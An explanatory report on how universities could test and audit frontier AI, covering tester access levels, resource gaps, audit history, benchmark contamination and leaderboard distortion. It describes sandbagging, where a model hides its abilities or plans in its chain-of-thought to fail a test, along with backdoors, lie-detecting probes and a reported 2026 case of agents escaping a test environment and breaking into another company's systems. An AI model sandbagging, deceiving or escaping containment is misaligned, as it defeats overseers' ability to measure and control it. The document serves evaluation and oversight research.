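# How academic researchers could evaluate and oversee frontier AI

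## Who builds frontier AI, who tests it, and what testers can see

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. The few companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are called developers below. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and governments and customers increasingly want someone else to test them too. An external evaluation is testing done by people who do not work for the developer. An audit is an independent check of a system or company against stated claims or standards.

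A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is noise. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. As the text passes through the network, each layer produces intermediate values called activations. The program then measures the prediction's error and calculates how that error would change if each weight rose slightly. These rates of change are called gradients. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens over more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on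 chosen examples. A developer can use it to teach a model to refuse help with weapons, for instance. Researchers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

Developers most often release a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. Other developers publish the model's weights, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and study its internals without permission. Either kind of model can run as an agent. Software carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, such as running code or opening a website, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the task ends. An agent's transcript is the stored record of its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results.

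### The gap in resources

University researchers invented most of the core techniques behind these systems, but universities now build almost none of the leading ones. Stanford HAI reports that of the 95 notable models the research group Epoch AI listed for 2025, companies produced 87, universities one, and companies and universities together five. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) gives an earlier count for 2023, with 51 models from industry and 15 from academia. The two years are not exactly comparable, because Epoch AI picks models by hand, for technical advances, historical significance or citations, and keeps revising its list, but revisions alone are unlikely to explain a drop from 15 to one.

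Computing power explains much of it. It is usually measured in H100s, processors that Nvidia makes for AI work. Harvard bought 384 of them in 2023, and in 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced a purchase of 600 and Princeton a purchase of 300, which placed all three among the best-equipped universities in the world. In the same week as Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000, more than a thousand times as many as Princeton. Individual academics have far fewer. In 2024, Stanford HAI put the typical allowance at one to eight processors for those with any access at all. By early 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, a total that had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

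Funding is just as uneven between universities and companies. The computation for one model, Google's Gemini Ultra, cost almost $200 million in 2023. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) points out that the US federal government put $1.5 billion into non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, and that Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Quartz, citing the 2026 index, puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Researchers have gone where the resources are. In 2011, new AI PhDs split evenly between universities and companies, but by 2020 nearly 70% went to companies. The 2024 Stanford brief compares an average US computer science professor's salary of $113,000 with total pay of $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta.

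Even a university with enough processors would lack the training details needed to reproduce many leading models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest systems.

### Four kinds of tester

A developer's own staff see the most, because they can work with the weights, the training data and every intermediate version of a model. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), they also did most of the testing of closed models as of January 2024, and their employers chose which methods and results to publish. But these staff do not make the final decision on safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version),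 an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Government institutes also test frontier AI, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their access depends largely on companies' goodwill. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their classifiers, the separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, along with details of how the safeguards work and where they were known to fail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) collects these cases and notes that UK AISI had less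 than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Specialist non-profits and firms, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, test models under contract or by agreement. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers by default receive models that are public or ready for release. For tests that require more access, OpenAI has supplied early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), "helpful-only" versions that answer any request however harmful, and the model's chain-of-thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay them regardless of their findings, though some decline. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch, which Apollo Research criticises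 in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI began embedding four such organisations in the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Researchers told NPR that the access was narrower than OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Academics mostly have the same commercial access to closed models as any customer. At poorer universities, that can mean a free tier that the company may slow down or withdraw at any time. Casper and colleagues observe that academics have historically done most of their evaluation work on models whose weights, data and methods are open. Some academics also work as outside experts recruited by a developer, or jointly with a specialist group. The paper by Casper and colleagues is an example of such joint work, and its authors include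 researchers from MIT, Harvard and Apollo Research.

### Kinds of access

The standard terms for describing a tester's access come from the same paper. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Casper and colleagues compare this to judging a piece of software without reading or changing its source code. Grey-box access is a broad category in which the tester also sees some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. With white-box access, the tester can inspect the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model. With "de facto white-box" access, the tester can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

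Outside-the-box access is access to information about a model, such as its training data, code, documents and internal test results. It is separate from white-box access, rather than a higher level of it. Having all of a model's weights lets testers run experiments that documents alone would not allow, but the weights don't show how the developer selected the training data.

Charnock and colleagues build on this distinction by also considering how much time evaluators get. They focus on testing for dangerous capabilities and start from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign. The Code commits signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. Each level combines a degree of access to the model, an amount of information about it and a period for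 the work.

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. A sampling algorithm then uses the probabilities to pick a token. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of those probabilities. A loss function measures the model's error during training. The system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places before a user's input. Each level of access includes everything in the one before.

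| | Access level 1 | Access level 2 adds | Access level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Inputs and outputs; checkpoints; helpful-only version; chain-of-thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; choice of sampling algorithm; log-probabilities; filter responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with the tester's own loss function; the filters themselves |
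| Training data | Topics left out; hazardous topics left in; subjects of fine-tuning | Nothing further | Detailed contents; how the developer chose and cleaned the data |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Non-public tool settings; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
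| Safeguards | List of measures; design and accuracy of filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Level 1 might suit a minor update, level 2 a model with a marked jump in ability, and level 3 a model whose release depends on the result. The authors think developers can already provide level 2. In January 2026, practice was well short of that, and the time given to testers was often less than even level 1's 20 business days, a figure taken from the Code. The outside testers of two Claude models had about a week, and no developer appeared to have given anyone longer than 20 days. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, but it covers OpenAI's own alignment tests rather than a new model's dangerous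 abilities.

The three components can only partly make up for one another. Detailed documents are of little use to a team with five days to read them. Log-probabilities save time because they give firmer results from fewer trials. But a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, remains very hard to find from the outside, even for a tester who has the full training data.

### One question at three levels

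If a new model scores badly on a test of laboratory virology, testers can't tell why from the score alone. The model may not know the material, or it may know it but refuse to answer because of its fine-tuning or system prompt. A filter may have removed the answer before it reached the tester, or the tester may have worded the questions badly. The model may also be sandbagging, which OpenAI defines as intentionally underperforming or hiding its abilities when it detects a test.

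At level 1, the tester can rule out several explanations for a low score. A helpful-only version of the model removes refusals, switching off the filters shows whether they were blocking answers, and the tester can read the system prompt. If the score stays low, the tester can look in the chain-of-thought, where the model may have plainly written a plan to fail. OpenAI concedes that some cases might be detectable only there. Checkpoints offer a cruder clue, since a score that rose during training and then collapsed in the final version would need explaining. Finding no sign of deliberate failure at level 1 proves little, because the chain-of-thought may leave things out and no tester can try more than a small fraction of the possible prompts.

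Level 2 lets the tester push. Fine-tuning on a small set of virology questions with good answers is one way to do so: if the score leaps after a few examples, the knowledge was probably there beforehand, although the more examples the tester uses, the more likely it becomes that the training taught the model something new. Log-probabilities help in another way. If a model gives a particular correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who can only sample will need about 1,000 attempts, on average, to see it once. A tester with log-probabilities adds them up over the tokens of that answer,

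log P(answer) = Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens),

and has the figure after a single pass. The measure can also expose avoidance. On multiple-choice questions a model with no knowledge should favour the correct option about as often as chance predicts. If it consistently rates the correct option far below chance, it must in some sense be able to pick that option out.

With level 3 access, testers can look inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, on cases where the model is known to be holding back, and then run it during the virology test. They can also alter the activations directly and see whether the score rises, or use gradients to search systematically for inputs that unlock an ability, rather than relying on trial and error. The information provided at this level matters as much as these methods.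 A breakdown of the training data shows whether it included much virology, and the developer's full test reports show whether its own staff obtained a higher score, and how. As of January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the case for these methods rests on experiments with open-weight models.

### The choice for universities

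A department with a few dozen processors and a handful of doctoral students cannot do everything described in the preceding pages, and people disagree about what it should do first. The 2024 Stanford brief argues that academia must play a leading role in developing frontier AI, and that governments should keep investing so that it can. Chesterman and Loy, of the National University of Singapore, think universities cannot compete in development and should stop measuring themselves against companies. They want universities to become evaluators and curators of knowledge. But governments and specialist groups already test frontier models, with closer ties to the developers and better access than most professors can expect. Universities therefore have to choose whether to spend their limited people and money on building models and benchmarks, on examining the models that companies build, or on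 some part of that examination that other testers cannot or will not do.

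## The case for universities turning to oversight

Chesterman and Loy make the fullest recent case for universities to examine frontier AI instead of competing to build it. They argue that a university's authority comes both from its discoveries and from practices such as peer review and open methods, which let people trust a claim without having to trust the person who makes it. These practices become more valuable when AI can produce plausible papers and data at almost no cost. Chesterman and Loy therefore want universities to audit the models that scientists use and to scrutinise what the industry says about its products. If society needs publicly accountable bodies to evaluate those models, they write, universities are "the obvious hosts".

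The argument has four premises, and evidence could count against each of them.

Supporters first argue that universities cannot compete on scale. Universities have too few processors, and *Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023) also points out that doctoral students need several first-author papers within a few years, while a large training project can occupy a whole team for years and yield one paper with one first author. This premise would no longer hold if a public consortium trained a leading model or if a discovery made scale matter much less.

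Universities also don't sell frontier AI. AAAI (2025), the main scientific society for AI, says academia has a natural role in ethics and safety because it is "not constrained by a duty to shareholders". That is true, but it doesn't make academics independent. Togelius and Yannakakis, for example, are professors who also co-founded an AI company. Companies also fund university research, and the MIT project behind Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* lists Microsoft and IBM among its funders. If academics with company funding turned out to judge their funders' models more leniently than other academics do, this argument for university oversight would be much weaker.

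The claim about expertise is harder to assess. *Can Universities Combat the ‘Wrong Kind of AI’?*, by the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi in Communications of the ACM, says that universities have a range of talent "that even the big tech titans cannot match". An audit of a medical chatbot, for example, might need doctors to recognise a dangerous answer, lawyers to say who is liable for it and social scientists to measure how patients respond. The claim is probably weakest for computer security, where companies have a strong commercial interest. It would be wrong if company teams with their own doctors and lawyers found the same problems as university teams. Departments on the same campus also don't necessarily work together, and AAAI notes that many barriers to interdisciplinary research remain.

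The last premise is that companies have little reason to study their own failures publicly. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that the companies with the most data on how people use AI have the least incentive to study the resulting harms publicly, since detailed records of bias or privacy leaks could help someone sue them. Companies do have good commercial reasons to find and fix many faults in private, and they publish some failures. Anthropic, for example, has reported that people used its Claude models for recruitment fraud and to develop malware. The premise would be wrong if companies published damaging findings about their own products about as readily as outsiders do.

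Even if all four premises are true, what universities should do also depends on their purpose and on whether someone else could do the work better.

### From housing audits to AI audits

The idea of auditing software from outside is older than today's language models. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the "audit study" to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers later used the same approach to study hiring, for instance by sending employers equally strong résumés, some under the name Emily and others under the name Lakisha. Because they assigned the names at random, a difference in employers' responses was evidence of discrimination.

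*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed doing something similar to online platforms. It opens with the example of SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system, which often listed the airline's own flights above cheaper and faster ones. The airline's president told Congress that the airline had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984, US regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

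Sandvig and colleagues describe five ways to audit a platform. Researchers can read its code, ask users what they see, send it automated queries, create fake accounts controlled by software, or recruit people to act as testers. They thought the last was the most promising, partly because automated queries and fake accounts could break US computer-crime law. They had doubts about reading code. Reddit had published most of its ranking algorithm, yet expert programmers disagreed about what one part of it did, and investigators had to run data through it to find out.

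Sandvig and colleagues also expected algorithm audits to have an "inherently oppositional character" and to provoke organised resistance from companies. Their reason was that a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, while an audit of a search engine is in practice an audit of Google.

By 2021, there was enough of this work for a long survey, *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), which Sandvig co-wrote. That year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, credited academic and civil-society groups with pioneering methods for auditing online platforms. It asked policymakers to support audits by academic labs and to let regulators penalise platforms that obstruct them.

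Togelius and Yannakakis approached the subject as academics worried about staying relevant. Their list of options includes giving up, trying to scale anyway, working on small models and founding a company. One option, "Analysis Instead of Synthesis", is to study publicly available models and keep finding ways to break them. Another is to do research that companies "wouldn't do" because it might embarrass them. They don't rank the options or propose that academics oversee companies.

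The Brookings article proposes academic oversight in one sentence, which calls for resources and access so that academics or other publicly minded experts can "audit the most consequential industry systems". Most of its other proposals, such as public computing power and better academic pay, would help academics build AI. The article treats building and auditing as connected, because academics with neither access to a company's system nor a competing model of their own will struggle to work out why that system is biased.

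Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, offer something closer to a research agenda. They define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. It could help in three ways: by showing where governments need to intervene, by informing their choice between policies, and by making rules easier to enforce. Their catalogue covers six abilities:

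- assessing AI systems;
- giving outsiders access to them;
- verifying claims about them;
- securing them;
- turning policy goals into technical requirements;
- monitoring the wider industry.

"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance", by Reuel and colleagues, groups most of the problems by whether they concern data, computing power, models or deployment, and suggests problems for people from seven technical backgrounds. A cryptographer, for example, could look for ways to let outsiders study a dataset without exposing private information, and a hardware engineer could work on verifying what a group of chips has computed. The catalogue leaves out law, medicine and social science, so it covers only part of the expertise that supporters say universities have. Reuel and colleagues also warn that some of these aims conflict, since broad access to a system can make it less secure.

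*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop where some participants wanted developers to produce basic models of the risks from their systems, and outside evaluators to challenge those models with independent information. Participants also said that the same organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it, a conflict of interest that universities would have to avoid.

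### Four kinds of work

Together, these proposals suggest a programme of white-box evaluation, action auditing, checks on company conduct and lawful access. None of the documents sets out all four as a programme for universities.

White-box evaluation is the part closest to ordinary computer science. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to tell lies from honest replies by four open-weight language models. They varied how deep into the model the probes had access, how many replies they collected and how large the probes were. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial, and larger probes and more data helped modestly. When they tested the probes on unfamiliar types of lie, deeper access didn't always help, but larger probes still did. Researchers could next study which activations, if any, let a probe trained on known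 types of lie detect a new one. The largest probe had only about 30,000 weights, while the largest language model had 72 billion, so most of the computation in such a study would go to running the language models.

Action auditing means establishing from records what an agent did and whether it had authority to do it. The subject gained some urgency in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Universities don't need OpenAI's records to study the more basic question of how often an investigator who has only the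 transcripts can identify the actions that broke an agent's instructions. A team could run open-weight agents on a private network, record every action separately, and compare that record with the investigator's conclusions.

A model can pass every test while the company that built it ignores its own safety rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore argues for assessing whole companies, including their organisational practices and information security, rather than only individual models. Assessors could check whether a developer completed every test its published policy required before releasing a model, and whether the people who approved the release saw the results. This work would require documents and interviews more than computing power, which suits lawyers and social scientists. But it would also require the company's cooperation or a regulator's authority. Without either, academics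 can only compare what a company promised with what it later published.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who can use their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats. One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects researchers acting in good faith. To see whether safe harbours work, researchers could check whether outsiders test a company's models more often, and publish more critical findings, after the company adopts one. Strauss and colleagues propose sharing records of how people use AI. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under non-disclosure agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

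### What companies and universities publish

Strauss and colleagues also provide the best evidence on whether universities already study what companies neglect. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research with the help of an OpenAI model. Of these, 795 were academic and 383 were corporate.

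The figures below divide the credit for joint papers, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI. The team counted papers on particular risks by searching titles and abstracts for keywords.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Share on safety and reliability | 12% | 16% |
| Average citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
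| Papers on medical uses | 53 | 9 |
| Papers on misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Papers on factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Papers on audits, disclosure and standards | 15 | 7 |

Company research concentrates on testing models before release and on alignment (training models to behave as intended). Research on ethics and bias is much more prominent at universities. Only 4% of corporate papers address the risks that appear once people are using a system, and Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks.

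This supports the case for reorientation less than it first seems to. The academic figure is only 6%, and keyword searches are a crude way to measure a gap that small. Companies also devote a larger share of their papers to safety. The row on audits and disclosure weakens the case most, because it is the closest to the work supporters want universities to do, and it accounts for less than half a percent of papers from both universities and companies. As of early 2025, leading universities had barely taken up this role. There may be plenty of room for academics to do this work, or they may lack the access or the incentive to do it.

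Another objection is that few people read academic safety research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. The nine corporate papers on medical uses have 1,239 citations in total, compared with 880 for the 53 academic ones. After allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues found that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of an academic paper of being among the most-cited 1%.

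Some researchers also doubt that academics know enough about current systems. An interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suspected "some prejudice" against academic work among AI safety researchers. An interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called academics "less clued in than many people in the general public".

Supporters can reply that citations are a poor measure of an audit's value. Strauss and colleagues point out that citations don't measure originality, since companies often refine ideas that began in universities. Researchers may also write audits for people outside academia, and an audit with few citations could matter a great deal if a regulator reads it. Sandvig and colleagues explain that researchers kept discrimination audits simple so that judges and lawyers could understand them, and that the results often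 served as evidence in court and in policy debates.

The reply is weaker against the charge that academics are out of touch, because an auditor who misunderstands current systems will test for the wrong things. Better access would help, but it would not by itself give academics the experience developers' staff gain from working on these systems every day.

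## The case for universities continuing to build models and benchmarks

Brookings' point that a model's bias is hard to explain from outside is also a reason for universities to keep building models. The bias may come from the training data or from the answers the developer rewarded. The most direct way to find out is to change one of these, retrain the model and compare the two versions. A company is unlikely to do that for an outsider, so academics who want to run such experiments need their own models. They may also need the experience, since someone who has never trained a large model will find it hard to judge whether an explanation is plausible or just convenient.

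Stanford HAI wants academia to help lead frontier development "to ensure that we can understand and safely deploy the technology". It also worries about students. If they can learn how the most powerful systems work only by joining a company, regulators and auditors will probably have to recruit from the companies they examine.

Public science also needs public models. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), an essay by four of the institute's leaders, traces modern AI to openly shared work, such as the back-propagation algorithm (the method for calculating gradients) and the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. It contrasts this history with Google DeepMind's decision to introduce six-month embargoes on papers.

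In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski objects to a handful of companies deciding who can work at the frontier and what they can study. His example is an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could silently degrade answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. A researcher affected by such a policy would unknowingly measure a weakened model. Konwinski also thinks AI will become safer the way aviation and medicine did, through many people finding and challenging mistakes.

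The argument that evaluators need experience building models is convincing for technical work, but checking a company's conduct doesn't require that experience. Even for technical work, the argument only supports academics training some models, not necessarily the largest ones. The size they need depends on how closely the faults of small models resemble those of large ones, and funding limits the size they can train.

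### What the proposals would cost

Stanford HAI's 2024 brief calls for more public money, larger research teams and new government-backed institutions. It cites a proposal from the US National Security Commission on AI for $32 billion a year of federal spending on non-defence AI. That is about 21 times what federal agencies gave academic AI research in 2021, but Stanford HAI considers even this too little, because industry was investing more than ten times as much. The brief gives the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which offers academics access to more than 10,000 H100s, as one example to follow. It also proposes teams like those at the physics laboratory CERN, and changes to how universities award credit and tenure. That might remove an obstacle Togelius and Yannakakis identified, which is that doctoral students need first-author papers. The 2025 essay adds software engineers to the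 teams and proposes linked research centres on several continents, but doesn't estimate the cost.

Konwinski wants a "research commons" that would give academics from many institutions frontier-scale computing power, leading models and operational support. He doesn't say what it would cost, though he puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He concedes that the commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies, but hopes that limited resources would push its members to explore architectures and evaluations that companies overlook.

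Fully open models are much cheaper. Their makers publish the training data, code and recipe as well as the weights, so researchers can look for the text that taught a model a particular behaviour. In September 2025, EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre released one called Apertus. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so this version needed about

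6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

In a well-run training job, an H100 performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that speed, the training would take about 4.4 million processor-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $9 million, not counting salaries and failed attempts.

Universities could spend even less by skipping pretraining, the long first stage of training. In *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, Nathan Schneider proposes that they jointly run existing open-weight models on shared servers. He projects that this would cost no more per user than universities' recent deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, but AI tools produced the projections, and he says he can't fully stand behind them. The cooperative could let researchers at member universities study anonymised records of how people use AI, which companies mostly keep to themselves, though it would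 not produce a new frontier model.

### Is scale out of reach?

Anthropic's figures suggest that the gap in computing power is less decisive than proponents of reorientation assume. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

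Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. Kaplan uses these results to show how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. This is encouraging for universities, because they can apply later stages of training to an open-weight model without paying for pretraining.

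The table below shows how long runs of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations would take on various sets of processors. It uses the same speed per processor as the estimate for Apertus and assumes that the owner used all the processors only for each run.

| Owner | H100s | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 300 | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| University of Texas at Austin | 600 | 1.3 years | 13 years |
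| Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| Meta (2024 purchase) | 350,000 | 20 hours | 8 days |

No single American university could sensibly attempt the larger run, but a national centre could. At $2 per processor-hour, it would cost about $140 million, less than half a percent of the $32 billion proposal. Anthropic's largest models may have needed more. The company's statement covers only "most" of its models, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

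The final training run is also only part of the expense. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need processors too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

By this formula, a public laboratory with as much research labour as a company but a tenth of its computing power would progress at about 35% of the company's pace. With a thousandth of the computing power, it would manage less than 5%. The exponents are rough, but they may help explain why a commons could do useful research and still fall further behind each year.

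Small experiments can also produce misleading results. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements do little for small models, or even harm them, and become valuable only as training runs grow. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university team that tried the design on small models might reasonably abandon it. If algorithms now matter so much, company secrecy becomes a bigger obstacle, because a government that buys processors for its universities can't easily buy unpublished methods as well.

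Cheap experiments can reveal a good deal about how AI improves. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared small models trained with different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Each of the largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, which would take one H100 about seven hours. The result may not hold for frontier models, and the tests were fairly easy. The experiment would have been impossible without open recipes and data.

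Universities can't expect to keep pace with the leading companies, even with generous public funding. That is a good reason to stop competing with them, but not to stop training models for experiments.

### What a benchmark score means

Benchmarks usually cost far less to build than models, and academics have long built them. Their main weakness is poor construct validity, which means they may not measure what people take them to measure. If people vote for the better of two answers, for example, the result shows which answers they like, and they may like a confident answer that is wrong. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI capability has some version of this problem, and points out that no scale exists on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement.

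METR's "time horizon" shows why the scale matters. An AI system with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. After METR revised the test, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the results of seven systems on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the differences between systems were 1.2 times as large on the new version, so a horizon twice as long as another system's on the old version was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Anyone who joined the old and new results into one series could mistake the change of test for faster progress.

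A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on a benchmark for reproducing results in 2024 and had saturated it 15 months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Saturation is a particular problem for doctoral students, who could spend two years on a benchmark and find it obsolete by the time they publish.

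A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports that easy questions are more likely to leak, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and circulate them less. Much of the useful information in an old benchmark may therefore come from a few hard questions that haven't leaked.

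To study contamination properly, researchers need a model whose training they control. For *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), they took Pythia-160M, a small model with 160 million weights, and trained it for another 400 steps on ordinary text mixed with 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They kept another 200 questions out of the training data for comparison. Each leaked question appeared four times, and the team tried four kinds of leak:

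- the exact question and answer;
- a paraphrase that kept the answer;
- the same words in a different order;
- the answer or its explanation alone.

Two automated judges checked the paraphrases and accepted 138 of the 200. Because the team knows which questions leaked, it can test whether an audit method finds them.

Earlier results from deliberately contaminated models are discouraging. *Excess Separability* (2026) reproduces tests on two models, with 124 million and 1.4 billion weights, whose training data included one benchmark once and another twice. All the detection methods in those tests performed within a few points of chance, including one that reads activations. The usual measure is the probability that a method rates a leaked question as more suspicious than a clean one, so pure guessing scores 0.5. With 200 questions of each kind, the standard error for guessing is

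√[(200 + 200 + 1) / (12 × 200 × 200)] ≈ 0.03,

and a method has to score about 0.56 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is clean, at least when each question leaked only once or twice. Some researchers keep their questions off the web until publication, as in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), which compares 20 models.

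### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Developers can also distort a ranking by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began as an academic project and became the best-known public ranking of language models. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two scores:

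P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

A model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of votes, and one with a lead of 11 points about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Meta did not have to publish the scores of the variants it rejected. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

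Publishing only the best score is misleading because each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. Some variants do well partly by luck, and the highest scorer is likely to be one of them. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

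The site also gives developers useful data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had received less than 30% between them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its gains on other tasks were limited, so it had learned to do well on Arena-style questions more than it had improved in general.

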